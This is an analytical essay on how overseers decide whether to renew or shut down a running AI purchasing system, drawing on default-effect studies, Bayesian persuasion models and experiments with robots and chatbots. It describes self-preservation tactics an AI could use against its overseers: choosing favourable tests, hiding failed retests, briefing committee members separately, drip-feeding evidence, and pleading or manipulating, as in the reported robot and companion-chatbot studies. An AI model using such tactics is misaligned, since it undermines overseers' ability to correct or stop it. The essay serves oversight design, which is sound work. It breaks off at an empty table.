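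### Overseers who have to justify themselves

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people to play drug regulators deciding whether to allow an anticoagulant on the market. If the drug was new, they wanted it to save at least twice as many lives as it endangered. When they expected to have to justify their decision, they sometimes demanded a ratio as high as nine to one. Prentice and Koehler (2003), in *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making*, quote Tetlock's finding that these participants also tried to avoid deciding about a new drug that would harm some people, either by referring the matter to another agency or by waiting for more evidence.

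Delay counts against the persuader under a renewal rule, so making the committee answerable for its choices could strengthen the rule by making members both more demanding and slower. But Tetlock's strict standard applied to drugs that were not yet part of the status quo, and overseers might not see the purchasing system that way. It needs permission, as a new drug does, but it has been in use for months, like a drug already on the market.

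A mock-jury study gives another reason to doubt that members would treat a lapse as the safe choice. Prentice and Koehler presented hundreds of jurors with two negligence cases, one against a doctor and the other against a stockbroker. They varied whether the defendant had acted or held back, and whether that choice was conventional. When things went wrong, the jurors blamed and punished defendants more heavily for unconventional choices, but whether the defendant had acted made essentially no difference.

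In most everyday cases, doing nothing is also normal, so some experiments on omission bias may have measured a preference for what is normal. In a later paper, *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov address this objection and other researchers' suggestions that people sometimes prefer action to inaction.

Letting the permission expire requires no action, but for an AI system in daily use it may still be the abnormal course. If every other department renews its systems each month, a committee that lets one lapse will look careless when orders go astray, and its members are unlikely to be excused because they only failed to vote. The reverse would hold in an organisation where systems often lapse and come back later. The rule sets the default, but custom determines what people regard as normal, so two companies with the same renewal rule could get opposite behaviour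 from their overseers. A persuader that wants an easy renewal could appeal to custom by pointing out, truthfully, that nobody else has ever let such a system stop.

### How strong are default effects?

Research on defaults has measured some of this, mostly for choices that people make alone. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reviews an experiment in which 82% of people agreed to be organ donors when donation was the default, and 42% agreed when not donating was the default. With no default, 79% agreed. In a study of new employees, 86% joined a retirement plan when enrollment was automatic, and 50% joined when they had to sign up.

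A meta-analysis of 58 such studies, with 73,675 participants, found an average effect of *d* = 0.68, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. For a yes-or-no choice, that is roughly the difference between 35% and 65% of people choosing an option. But as White and colleagues point out, individual effects ranged from −0.5 to 2, and the study features the analysts tested explained little of the variation. The average will also overstate the typical effect if researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

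Some defaults backfire. When researchers asked parents whether their sons should be vaccinated against human papillomavirus, 52% accepted if vaccination was the default and 75% if it was not. In another study, consumers who were sceptical of a default setting moved away from it. An average across shoppers, employees and parents is therefore a poor guide to how a particular committee would respond to an expiry date. It is more useful to ask why defaults work and whether the same causes would be present in the committee's case.

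One proposed reason people accept defaults is that changing them takes effort. The effort of casting a single vote is trivial compared with the stakes of running an AI system. Getting three busy people to read the papers and meet takes more effort, though the persuader can make it easier. The meta-analysis found no sign that defaults worked better in studies where ease was a likely reason to accept them, but few of those studies involved anything as hard to arrange as a committee meeting.

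People may also take the default as advice from whoever set it. Members could infer from a renewal rule that its designers think the system should be off unless someone makes a good case for it. This would most influence members who respect the designers and know less than they do. A security specialist on the committee might ignore the advice, and a member who thinks lawyers added the expiry date as a formality would not see it as advice at all. The company could make its view clear by stating in the rule why the permission expires.

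The remaining explanation is that people treat the default as their starting point and see any departure from it as a loss. In the meta-analysis, effects were stronger where people took the default to be advice or to reflect the status quo. In most default studies, the default easily passes for the status quo because nothing else is already in place. An employee enrolled in a retirement plan, for example, already has the plan. The purchasing committee, however, has a running system that the default will stop, so members may see the shutdown as the loss, which would work against the default. For that reason alone, the average of 0.68 probably overstates the effect of an expiry date on members' votes.

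### When people have time to decide

Overseers also have longer to think than the participants in many default experiments. White and colleagues gave 122 online participants a 10-cent bonus and asked whether they would donate it to a children's cancer charity. Some would donate unless they clicked a smiley face, and others only if they clicked it. The researchers recorded how long each person took, and in three further experiments they controlled the time, sometimes allowing only two seconds.

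Across these experiments and several pilot studies, making donation the default raised donations when people had little time to decide, but had little or no effect when they had longer. The effect appeared under short limits even when participants did not know their time was limited, which suggests that the cause was a lack of opportunity to choose differently rather than a feeling of pressure. Two earlier studies by other researchers found that time made no difference. In one of them, even the quick deciders took about 20 seconds, which White and colleagues suspect was already too long for the effect to show.

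If the same holds for larger decisions, an expiry date will have little influence on a member who reads the papers and thinks about them. The default would still decide the outcome when nobody does. That may be why automatic enrolment works so well for retirement plans, since an employee may have weeks to fill in a form and never spend ten minutes on it.

The purchasing committee is in a similar position. A long notice period before each renewal gives members more time to deliberate, but also more time to put off the decision. If the chair sets aside half an hour for it on a fixed date, members are more likely to decide on the merits, and the default has less influence.

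### Newspaper trials that renew or cancel themselves

The closest field test of the two defaults comes from newspaper subscriptions. For *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (2026), Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain worked with a large European daily in 2018 to show randomly chosen trial offers to about 1.4 million readers who had reached its paywall. Some offers turned into a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled, while others ended with the trial unless the reader renewed. The trials lasted two or four weeks and cost either nothing or €0.99. After the trial, everyone faced the same prices, €19.99 a month for two months and then €34.99 a month.

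The default of cancellation was easier to escape than the default of renewal. To cancel, a subscriber had to call, write or use a contact page, whereas a reader could renew by clicking a link in an email that arrived about five days before the trial ended. The newspaper sent several more emails to those who did not respond, and also prompted readers on its website. The publisher was thus a mild sort of persuader, and it made renewing as easy as it could.

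Among readers who took a two-week trial for €0.99, 85 of the 182 with automatic renewal were subscribers in the two weeks after the trial ended. With automatic cancellation, the figure was 75 of 475. Even with the reminders, only about one in six continued when they had to decide to, compared with nearly half when renewal was automatic. The two groups are not perfectly comparable, because readers chose whether to accept the offer and the offers attracted different people.

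Miller and colleagues allowed for this in a model of who accepts each offer and who later leaves. They estimated that inertia-prone subscribers have an 85% chance each month of not cancelling a subscription they no longer want (95% confidence interval 74% to 90%). At that rate, 38% of unwanted subscriptions are still running after six months and 14% after a year. If the committee were equally slow to cancel a purchasing system it no longer wanted, continuation by default would keep the system running for months.

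Usage data support the idea that many of these subscriptions were unwanted. Of the subscribers in that two-week group who stayed on through automatic renewal, only 49% visited the site in the fortnight after the trial, compared with 91% of those who had actively renewed. Requiring active renewal kept the people who were using the newspaper and shed most of the rest.

The same sorting could happen with AI systems. A forgotten system that still has access to company accounts would probably lapse, which improves safety because nobody is watching it. A system that handles hundreds of orders a day has users who will notice the expiry date, or at least notice when the orders stop, and they would probably renew it. The renewal rule would then have the least effect on the systems with the most contact with people, which have the best opportunities to persuade them.

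The study has no counterpart to the 85% figure for renewal, because it did not measure how often people lose something they want by failing to renew it. Miller and colleagues assumed that inertia does not prevent anyone from renewing, since a person who wants to read the newspaper will visit the site and see the prompt. That assumption is reasonable for a newspaper, but an overseer needs the missing figure to estimate how many good systems would lapse by accident. The study is strong evidence that people leave unwanted things running, but much weaker evidence that they let things they want stop.

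### People who expect to forget

Many readers seem to have anticipated that they might fail to cancel a subscription they didn't want. During the trial period, 35% fewer people subscribed when the newspaper offered automatic renewal than when it offered automatic cancellation, about the same effect as adding €4 to the trial price. Confusion about the terms is unlikely to explain the difference, because in a separate check, 98 of 101 people correctly identified which kind of offer they were shown.

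In the study's main model, 46% of potential subscribers were prone to inertia, and only about 8% of those did not expect it. That share was as high as 17% when the sample was chosen in other ways. The rest of the inertia-prone group knew they might not get round to cancelling, and accepted automatic renewal only if the trial was worth the risk. Over the whole study, which followed readers for 20 months after the trial, automatic renewal reduced the number of people who ever subscribed by 23%. It produced more subscription days in the first months, but that advantage was gone after about a year.

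These estimates come from a small share of the 1.4 million readers who saw an offer. Only 6,196 ever subscribed, and the model uses the 3,844 who did so during the trial period. Readers may also have avoided automatic renewal because the offer annoyed them. Miller and colleagues found signs of this in the long-run data, although in their model it was worth only a few cents a month.

Foresight of this kind gives overseers a reason to choose shutdown by default. A committee that knows it rarely revisits old decisions can set an expiry date while it is still paying attention, before the system has had months to persuade it. But the same foresight could also help the persuader at the start. Newspaper readers were more willing to try a subscription that would end by itself, and a company may be more willing to deploy an AI system on those terms. If automatic renewal cuts adoption by 35%, switching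 to automatic expiry raises it by about half. That figure may not apply to AI systems, but a rule that makes each system easier to stop could still lead a company to deploy more of them.

Economists have also studied existing subscribers. In *Selling Subscriptions* (2023), Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney used the expiry of payment cards, which occurs on dates unrelated to how much subscribers value the service. An expired card temporarily reverses the default, because payments stop unless the subscriber supplies new details. Einav and his co-authors found a high degree of inertia, and Miller and colleagues consider their own 85% figure consistent with that finding.

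Miller and colleagues object that studies of existing subscribers miss everyone who foresaw their own inertia and never subscribed, and so make people look more naive than they are. In their model, people who did not foresee their inertia were about 4% of potential subscribers but up to 20% of those paying full price in the first months after an automatically renewing trial. This selection may be less of a flaw for the purchasing committee. By the June review it already has the system, so existing subscribers are a better comparison than readers at the paywall, who resemble a committee still deciding whether to adopt.

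We can't infer from either study how an official would behave. A subscriber decides alone, loses a few euros by forgetting, and answers to nobody. A committee member has colleagues, a calendar and perhaps an assistant whose job is to prevent missed deadlines, which should raise *m* well above what the newspaper data suggest. But a committee can also fail in ways a subscriber can't, such as by having too few members present. The readers also received only standard emails as their trials ran out, so nobody argued with them, answered their objections or found out why a particular reader was hesitating.

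### When the overseer is an AI model

A company could also give the renewal decision to another AI model. OpenAI already uses automated investigators in a similar way, to examine possible problems before anyone pages the staff. An AI overseer would not miss a review through forgetfulness or boredom, as a person might. If it returned a decision at nearly every review, the default would matter directly only when the overseer crashed or lost its connection.

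The model might still lean towards one answer. It could have picked up a preference for inaction or the status quo from human writing, or a habit of refusing doubtful requests from safety training. A model that prefers to leave things alone might renew a running system, while one in the habit of refusing might turn down the renewal on the same evidence.

The method that Ritov and Baron used on people suggests a way to distinguish a model's status-quo bias from a bias towards the default. A developer could give the model the same evidence about a system in four versions, varying whether the system is running or off and whether it would be running or off if the model didn't reply. Decisions that follow the system's current state would indicate a status-quo bias, while decisions that follow the no-reply outcome would indicate a bias towards the default. The developer would also need to vary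 the wording so that "yes" sometimes means renewal and sometimes shutdown. A company that uses one model to review all its systems has particular reason to run the test, because any bias would push every decision in the same direction.

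## Does the default matter to an overseer who weighs evidence correctly?

An overseer with no bias towards inaction or the status quo still has to rely on evidence, and the persuader may control much of it. The purchasing system might influence which of its past orders the committee samples, or which safety test it takes before the June review. Economists call this kind of influence Bayesian persuasion, and Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) modelled it in a paper of that name. A sender chooses a test, and the receiver knows which one he chose. She sees the result, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and does what is best for her. The sender can't hide or alter the result, but he can still gain by choosing the right test.

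Their main example is a prosecutor facing a judge who thinks that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that always found the truth would lead her to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half the defendants it implicates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

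### The best test for a doubtful system

Suppose the purchasing committee is 60% confident that its system is safe, and will keep it running only if that confidence is at least 80%. That threshold makes sense if running an unsafe system for a month would cost $200,000 in bad orders and stopping a safe one for a month would cost $50,000. At 80% confidence, the expected loss is $40,000 whether the committee keeps the system running or stops it.

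With no new evidence, the committee stops the system. If a test always gave the right answer, the committee would keep the system on 60% of the time. The persuader's best test passes every safe system and three in eight unsafe ones. Of 100 systems like this one, 60 are safe and pass, and of the 40 unsafe ones, 15 pass and 25 fail. Since 60 of the 75 that pass are safe, a pass raises the committee's confidence that the system is safe to exactly 80%, and the committee keeps it on. A fail proves that the system is unsafe, and the committee stops it.

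The chance of approval is therefore 75%, or 0.6 divided by 0.8. The persuader can't raise it because a correct reasoner's possible beliefs after a test must average to the belief held before it. A 75% chance of ending at 0.8 and a 25% chance of ending at zero average 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating would give the persuader a better chance. The continuation probability, *c*, can be at most 75% at a single review by this committee, however eloquent the system is.

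The committee gains nothing from the test. If it skipped the test and stopped every system, it would lose $50,000 in the 60% of cases where the system is safe, or $30,000 on average. With the test, it never stops a safe system, but in 15% of cases it keeps an unsafe one and loses $200,000, which is also $30,000 on average.

If the system passes its test in January and no news arrives afterwards, the committee's confidence is still 80% in February, so the system needs no further test and has a 75% chance of lasting the year.

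### Changing the default and changing the threshold

None of these figures depends on what happens if nobody acts. The committee votes to stop when its confidence is below 80% if continuation is the default, and votes to renew when its confidence is 80% or more if shutdown is the default. The persuader picks the same test and succeeds equally often under both rules.

Kamenica and Gentzkow use "default action" to mean what the receiver would do without further evidence. For an overseer at 60% confidence, that action is stopping the system, even under a rule that keeps it running when nobody votes.

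A correct reasoner might still respond to the default if acting costs something. If passing a motion took $5,000 of staff time and doing nothing were free, the committee would stop a system under continuation by default only if its confidence was below 78%, and renew one under shutdown by default only if its confidence was above 82%. The persuader's best chance would be about 77% under the first rule and 73% under the second. How the committee breaks ties matters even less. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender wants. If an indifferent committee instead did nothing, a persuader facing a renewal vote would need a test that left confidence slightly above the threshold, which would barely reduce its chances.

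Raising the threshold has a larger effect. If the committee requires 90% confidence, the best test can pass only one in six unsafe systems, and the chance of approval falls to 67%.

| Confidence needed to keep the system | Chance of approval | Unsafe systems kept, per 100 reviews | Average loss per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 15 | $30,000 |
| 90% | 67% | About 7 | $13,300 |
| 100% | 60% | 0 | $0 |

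The committee does better with a stricter threshold than the harm from its possible mistakes would justify, because the persuader responds with a more informative test. If the committee requires certainty, the persuader's best choice is a test that always gives the right answer. Kamenica and Gentzkow note in a footnote that a receiver who can commit can force full disclosure by promising to take the sender's least favourite action whenever any doubt remains.

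The committee would find it hard to keep its promise. A persuader could offer a test that leaves the committee 85% confident after a pass. Keeping the system would then cost an expected $30,000 and stopping it $42,500, so the members would want to waive their 90% rule. A persuader that expects a waiver has no reason to offer the better test. *Information Bargaining* (2025) separates two sender advantages that earlier models had combined, controlling the information and committing first. The receiver could commit first instead. At the company, a board might set the standard before the system proposes any test and deny the committee the power to relax it.

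A renewal rule doesn't provide this commitment on its own, since the members can still vote to renew when they are 80% confident. OpenAI's 30-minute rule comes close to requiring certainty that an alarm is false, even though continuation is the default. In this model, much of the protection that people might credit to a shutdown default comes from the burden of proof and the overseers' ability to stick to it.

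A threshold can also be too strict. If the best available test can never make the committee more than 95% confident, a rule that requires 99% confidence will stop every system, safe or not. The average loss then returns to $30,000.

If the committee already trusts the system, the system does best with no test at all. At 85% confidence and an 80% threshold, it stays on without one, and a fully accurate test would cut its chance of approval from 100% to 85%. A system that has run for months without trouble may well be in this position. Requiring a test achieves little if the system can choose one it is bound to pass. Raising the threshold to 90% would give it a reason to seek real evidence, and its best test would succeed 94% of the time.

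### Hidden results and private briefings

An AI system may be able to test itself many times before anyone sees a result. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) drops the assumption that the sender must test in public and report everything. Instead, the sender privately runs as many tests as circumstances allow, then shows the receiver any results she likes. The receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender ran, but the sender can't fabricate a result.

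In their example, a buyer is 50% confident that a product is good and needs to be 75% confident to adopt it. With one public test, the seller's best chance of adoption is 67%. Now suppose the seller tests privately and, after each test, has an even chance of being able to run another. She chooses a stricter test, which a bad product passes only 20% of the time, and shows a pass if she gets one. Taken at face value, a pass would make the buyer 83% confident, but the buyer allows for failures the seller may have hidden and ends up 75% confident, so the chance of adoption is still 67%. Arieli and Stewart prove that the sender can do as well as with full commitment if she can always run at least one test and the receiver can take an action bad enough for the sender to serve as a punishment. The second condition always holds when the sender wants the same decision whatever the truth.

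The buyer must know roughly how many tests the seller could have run. If the buyer assumed a single public test, which a bad product passes one time in three, a seller with ten secret attempts could show a pass for 98% of bad products. The buyer would be 75% confident that the product was good when the evidence supported barely more than 50%. Software can often rerun a test with little effort, so an overseer could easily make this mistake. Logging every attempt would prevent this mistake.

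Claims that the receiver can't verify are harder for it to use, but repetition gives it some protection. In *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026), the receiver monitors how often the sender uses each message, which restricts the sender much as a partial commitment would. An overseer could likewise catch a purchasing system that reported good results far more often than safe systems should.

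Having several members on the committee gives the purchasing system another way to persuade it. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method extends easily to several receivers who see the same evidence, but not to receivers who get private evidence and care about one another's decisions. If the purchasing system can brief the five members separately, it could show all five a pass when it is safe. When it is unsafe, it could show a pass to three randomly chosen members in 62.5% of cases, and to nobody otherwise.

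Each member would then see a pass from an unsafe system 37.5% of the time, as with the public test. A pass would make each member 80% confident that the system is safe. Because three votes would be enough, the chance of approval would rise from 75% to 85%. The trick works only on members who judge by their own briefing. If they compared results, they would see the two fails and discover the trick. Even if they didn't, a careful member could reason that the vote splits three to two only when the system is unsafe. Making members share their evidence before voting would therefore help under either default.

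### Persuading the committee to wait

So far the committee has faced one decision, or a series of decisions with no new information between them. In practice, new information keeps arriving, and the committee can often stop the system later. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies a principal who can take an irreversible action at any time and an agent who wants her to delay. If the action is a final shutdown, the committee is the principal, the purchasing system is the agent, and leaving the system on is waiting.

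The value of acting depends on a public state, which keeps changing, and on a hidden fact that neither side knows at first. The agent can run tests that reveal something about the hidden fact. He must report every result, but he can't commit in advance to running particular tests.

Orlov and colleagues explain the main result with a two-period example, starting with the second period. Suppose the agent is so biased that he wants the principal to wait whatever the truth is. If she is already inclined not to use her last chance to act, he says nothing. If she is about to act, he runs a test that either strengthens her reasons to act or leaves her exactly indifferent, in which case she doesn't act. As with the judge, the test doesn't benefit her on average.

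In the first period, she knows this is coming, so she acts as she would if she expected no information from the agent, though she still allows for public news that may arrive. The agent again stays quiet unless she is about to act, then reveals just enough to give himself a chance of stopping her. Orlov and colleagues call this "pipetting" because the agent releases information drop by drop.

In a simplified example, the committee overseeing the purchasing system has two reviews left, in May and June, and each decides one month of operation. A safe system brings in $50,000 a month, and an unsafe one costs $200,000. Before the June review, there is a 50% chance that an outside audit will settle whether the system is safe. (Orlov and colleagues find much the same behaviour when the public news is about the hidden fact itself.) To continue in June, the committee needs to be at least 80% confident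 that the system is safe. In May, 73% is enough, because the audit might show that the system is worth keeping for June.

Of 800 such systems, 480 are safe, so the committee begins with 60% confidence that any one of them is safe. The persuader's May test passes all 480 safe systems and 180 of the 320 unsafe ones, which raises confidence in a system that passes to 73%. The committee stops the 140 that fail. The audit then settles half of the remaining cases and catches 90 unsafe systems. The other half contains 240 safe systems and 90 unsafe ones, and a second test fails 30 of the unsafe ones. Confidence in those that pass is now 80%, so they stay on.

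Over the two months, the unsafe systems cost $48 million and the safe ones bring in $48 million. The committee has held two reviews, seen two tests and caught 260 of the 320 unsafe systems, but the net gain is zero, the same as if it had stopped all 800 systems in May.

### When the persuader would sometimes agree to stop

The result changes if the agent and the principal sometimes want the same thing. Suppose the system's advocate is a manager who would also want it switched off if it proved unsafe, perhaps because bad orders would damage his own career. The committee can then expect him to reveal everything in June, since he also benefits from a full test.

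With that prospect, the committee needs only 67% confidence to continue in May, instead of 73%. If it starts at 70%, the manager can get the May renewal without producing any evidence. Because the later full disclosure is credible, the committee accepts an expected loss of $25,000 in May for an expected gain of $35,000 in June, which leaves it $10,000 better off for waiting.

In the full model, which has no final period, both kinds of behaviour can occur in turn. The agent may release information a little at a time for a while to keep the principal from acting early. If she becomes doubtful enough about acting, she then waits for him to reveal the rest. She will wait over a wider range of beliefs when their preferences are more alike and when the hidden information is more valuable to her.

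Orlov and colleagues apply the model to drug recalls, which resemble decisions about a running AI system because the product is already in use. A company gains from keeping a drug on the market and tolerates more risk than the regulator does. At first, the company does best by running noisy trials that are unlikely to uncover harm. If bad news accumulates, it eventually runs a highly informative trial and voluntarily withdraws the drug if the trial confirms the problem. The company takes this last step only if it would lose money on a sufficiently dangerous drug.

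An AI system that gains from running whether or not it is safe has no such point of agreement with its overseers. It corresponds to the strongly biased agent, whose tests do not benefit the committee on average. Orlov and colleagues suggest that a long series of inconclusive tests could be a warning sign. A committee might check its own records for such a series, especially one in which each test arrived just as members were losing confidence and did little more than restore it.

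The persuader might try to delay the overseer's decision by promising better evidence later. Orlov and colleagues find that a strongly biased agent would benefit from making such promises binding, and that companies can sometimes do this by having an independent contractor run their trials. But Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2024), in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, prove that in a broad class of problems about when to stop, the persuader can do as well without long-term commitment. It reveals more along the way, and because it can't take that information back, what it has already revealed keeps it to its original plan. Their result doesn't cover models like that of Orlov and colleagues, which combine changing public circumstances with limited commitment. Overseers who expect a persuader to be weaker because it can't make binding promises are therefore relying on a fairly specific feature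 of their situation.

### What fixed renewal dates would change

Orlov and colleagues don't study renewal rules, so this paragraph is an inference from their model. Fixed dates alone would not end pipetting, because the two-period example already has them. A system that knows the date of the June review can withhold evidence until then and produce just enough on the day.

However, fixed dates would take away the persuader's control over when the committee decides. In *Best Garbling is No Garbling* (2025), evidence arrives over time, and the sender chooses how much of it to pass on and when to stop and let the receiver act. The sender loses by delaying, but it loses nothing by passing on all the evidence, so its advantage can come entirely from timing.

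Suppose honest evidence about the purchasing system moves the committee's confidence up or down in small steps from 60%, and would eventually settle the matter. A persuader that could wait without penalty and call the vote when confidence first reached 80% would succeed 75% of the time. This matches the best test, even though the committee has seen every piece of evidence. If the overseers set the date of the vote, confidence may not have reached 80% by then, or may have reached it and fallen back. A system that can ask for early renewal whenever its recent record looks good would regain some of the advantage of choosing the date.

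The model also includes a case where a shutdown default might help even an overseer who weighs evidence correctly. Orlov and colleagues consider an agent who wants the principal to take the irreversible action sooner than she would like. Any partial evidence he gives makes her expect more, so she waits for it, and he ends up revealing everything at once. He can even do worse than if he had no information to reveal. This case matches a system that is off and whose advocates want permanent approval, provided the committee loses little by waiting.

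An ordinary renewal is different because approval lasts only a month, while refusal may be final. But if the committee can easily restart a lapsed system, it can let the system lapse and hold out for better evidence. It has less reason to do so than in the original model, since it can reverse its approval the next month. Still, this suggests that a lapse gives careful overseers more bargaining power when they can reverse the lapse.

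### A persuader that already knows the answer

An AI system may know things about itself that no test would show the committee. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016), in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, study an agent who knows the hidden fact from the start and can make claims about it but cannot prove them. One of their examples is a chief executive deciding when to close a plant. The local manager knows more about the plant's prospects but wants it to close later than the executive does, because he would have to relocate.

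In this model, the manager often reveals everything he knows, even though he is biased and can't prove his claims. He says nothing until the date when he would want to close the plant, and then recommends closing it. The chief executive then realises that she should have closed it earlier, but she can't go back, so the best she can do is close it at once. The manager has no reason to lie because he gets the timing he wants.

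To adapt a numerical example from the paper, suppose the best time to retire the purchasing system is between 12 and 24 months from now, with every date equally likely. The system knows the date but would prefer to run six weeks longer. If it could speak only once, at the start, it could credibly say only whether the date falls before or after month 21. The committee would then retire it in the middle of month 17 or month 23. If it can speak at any time, it recommends its own retirement six weeks after the best date, and the committee agrees. If the committee has heard nothing after 22 and a half months, it retires the system anyway. The committee's root-mean-square error falls from about 2.3 months to 1.4.

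The committee shouldn't hand the decision to the system. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko prove in *Online Appendix for Timing Decisions in Organizations* that a principal never gains by delegating to an agent who favours delay, and often loses. In the example, the committee can stop waiting after 22 and a half months because it has kept its authority. They also confirm that the argument applies to shutting down a project as well as starting one, as long as the bias isn't too large. In the version they solve, the manager reveals everything if closing the project costs him personally less than half of what the principal recovers from it.

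Independent monitoring helps the committee in two ways. Grenadier and colleagues add to their model a chance that the principal will discover the truth herself. She may then act at the right time without advice. The agent also speaks earlier, because silence is less likely to get him the delay he wants.

The default makes little difference here too. At each moment, the system in effect sends one of two messages, "keep waiting" or "stop now". It can send the first by staying silent under continuation by default, and the second by staying silent under a renewal rule. Changing what silence means doesn't change what the committee learns, provided that the committee knows which meaning applies and nothing else prevents it from acting.

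### Why the two models disagree about the strongly biased persuader

When the agent's bias is small, the principal in both models waits and in effect lets the agent choose the time. The models differ when the bias is large. In Grenadier and colleagues' model, the agent can't influence the principal by talking, because he would recommend waiting whatever he knew, so she ignores him and acts on her own information. In Orlov and colleagues' model, the agent can still delay her at least some of the time, because she can trust the result of a test even when she distrusts the person who chose it.

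A persuader's private knowledge matters less than its ability to prove things. Orlov and colleagues show that their results can hold even if the agent knows the hidden fact from the start, provided the principal judges him by his test results and infers nothing from his choice of test. So verifiable evidence, which overseers usually want, is also what gives a strongly biased persuader its influence. Refusing all evidence would not help the committee, since the tests in the two-month example left it no worse off, but it would do better to choose the tests itself.

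### When overseers update incorrectly

All these results assume that overseers draw the right conclusions from what they see and know what the persuader wants. The models of Kamenica and Gentzkow and of Orlov and colleagues also assume that the tests are verifiable. A persuader that exploits an overseer's mistakes in reasoning can exceed the 75% ceiling.

*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) models a receiver whose belief is distorted each time she updates it, and compares persuasion in one stage with persuasion in two. The number of stages could matter if, for example, the purchasing committee dismisses any fall in confidence of less than five percentage points as noise but takes every rise seriously. The persuader could then replace its one large test with many small ones, each of which should move confidence up or down by four points. Confidence would rise from 60% to 64% and eventually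 to 80%, without ever falling, even if the system was unsafe. Monthly renewals would give the persuader a regular chance to present the results.

Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that if persuasion systematically harms the people who receive it, limited rationality may be the reason. A company could look for such harm in its records. If its committees renew systems only when they are at least 80% confident that the systems are safe, then at least 80% of the renewed systems should prove safe. A much lower share would suggest that the committees had trusted the evidence too much and that the 75% ceiling no longer protected them.

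## How well can an AI argue for its own continuation?

How far a persuader can exceed that ceiling depends on how people respond when a machine asks to stay on. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...*, tested this with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each of 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with the robot. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to and said it was scared.

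When the robot objected to being switched off, 13 of 43 people left it on, compared with 1 of 42 when it stayed silent. People who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10 seconds if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not. Whether the robot had talked about itself beforehand or kept to the task made no clear difference to their decision.

The robot in this experiment stayed on unless the person held down a button, so its plea only had to stop people from acting. Some people left it on because they felt sorry for it or didn't want to go against its will, but others did so because they were surprised or afraid of operating it wrongly. If the robot had been about to switch itself off unless somebody held down the button, surprise and fear of mistakes would have made people less likely to keep it on. Pity could still have led people to hold down the button, but we can't tell from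 the experiment how many.

IEEE Spectrum's *Good news humans have trouble killing robots* describes an earlier experiment by Bartneck and colleagues in which people played a game with a robot for about eight minutes. The experimenters then told them to switch the robot off, which would permanently erase its memory and personality. The robot begged them not to. People hesitated about three times as long if it had made intelligent and agreeable suggestions during the game. Months of useful work might strengthen the purchasing system's plea in the same way.

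Later research with language models has studied smaller decisions, such as when to end a chat. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Some of the chatbots pleaded with the user, ignored the farewell or implied that the user needed permission to leave. All six tactics tested kept people talking longer than in the control conditions, though some people felt angry, guilty or creeped out, according to Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025).

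A chat ends if the user doesn't reply, so these chatbots had to persuade people to keep typing. This makes the experiment the closest available parallel to a renewal, although typing another sentence takes much less effort than attending a meeting and voting. No published test seems to have had a system plead with people who must act to keep it on. A simple way to run one would be to repeat the Nao experiment with a button that keeps the robot on instead of turning it off.

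### How persuasive current models are

An AI system probably has better methods than pleading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again.

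The AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did and 5.6 points further than the winners of a persuasion tournament. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. After eight more hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, the debaters were still about four points behind.

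Under a renewal rule, a persuader must not only change opinions but also get somebody to act. The fourth experiment comes closer to testing this because it measured donations. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a conversation on another subject, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by less than 7.

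Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. If two of the purchasing committee's five members favour renewal and three oppose it, the system needs to convert only one opponent. If it talked to each opponent separately and had the same success rate, it would have an 86% chance of converting at least one, compared with 56% to 71% for a human advocate.

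These figures are probably too high for a real committee. The people in the experiments were strangers to the persuader and had no responsibility for the outcome, whereas committee members know the system and may discount what it says about itself. None of the conversations was about whether to keep an AI running.

### A hearing compared with quiet influence

A renewal review may also give the AI an audience it would not otherwise have. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much such an audience matters. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and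 then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, which could have been chance. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale of opinion, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth as large as the effect of the open conversation.

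Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But people whose earlier conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded, so a passing remark may be a weak way to argue. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

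By inference, the AI can persuade more effectively by speaking at a renewal hearing than through quiet influence between reviews, which may achieve little. Suppose each of the five committee members would otherwise have a 50% chance of favouring the purchasing system, and the committee reaches a decision at 80% of its reviews. In the table, quiet influence raises each member's chance by 1 percentage point, and a hearing raises it by 21.

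| Rule and format | Chance of winning a vote | Chance of surviving the review |
|---|---|---|
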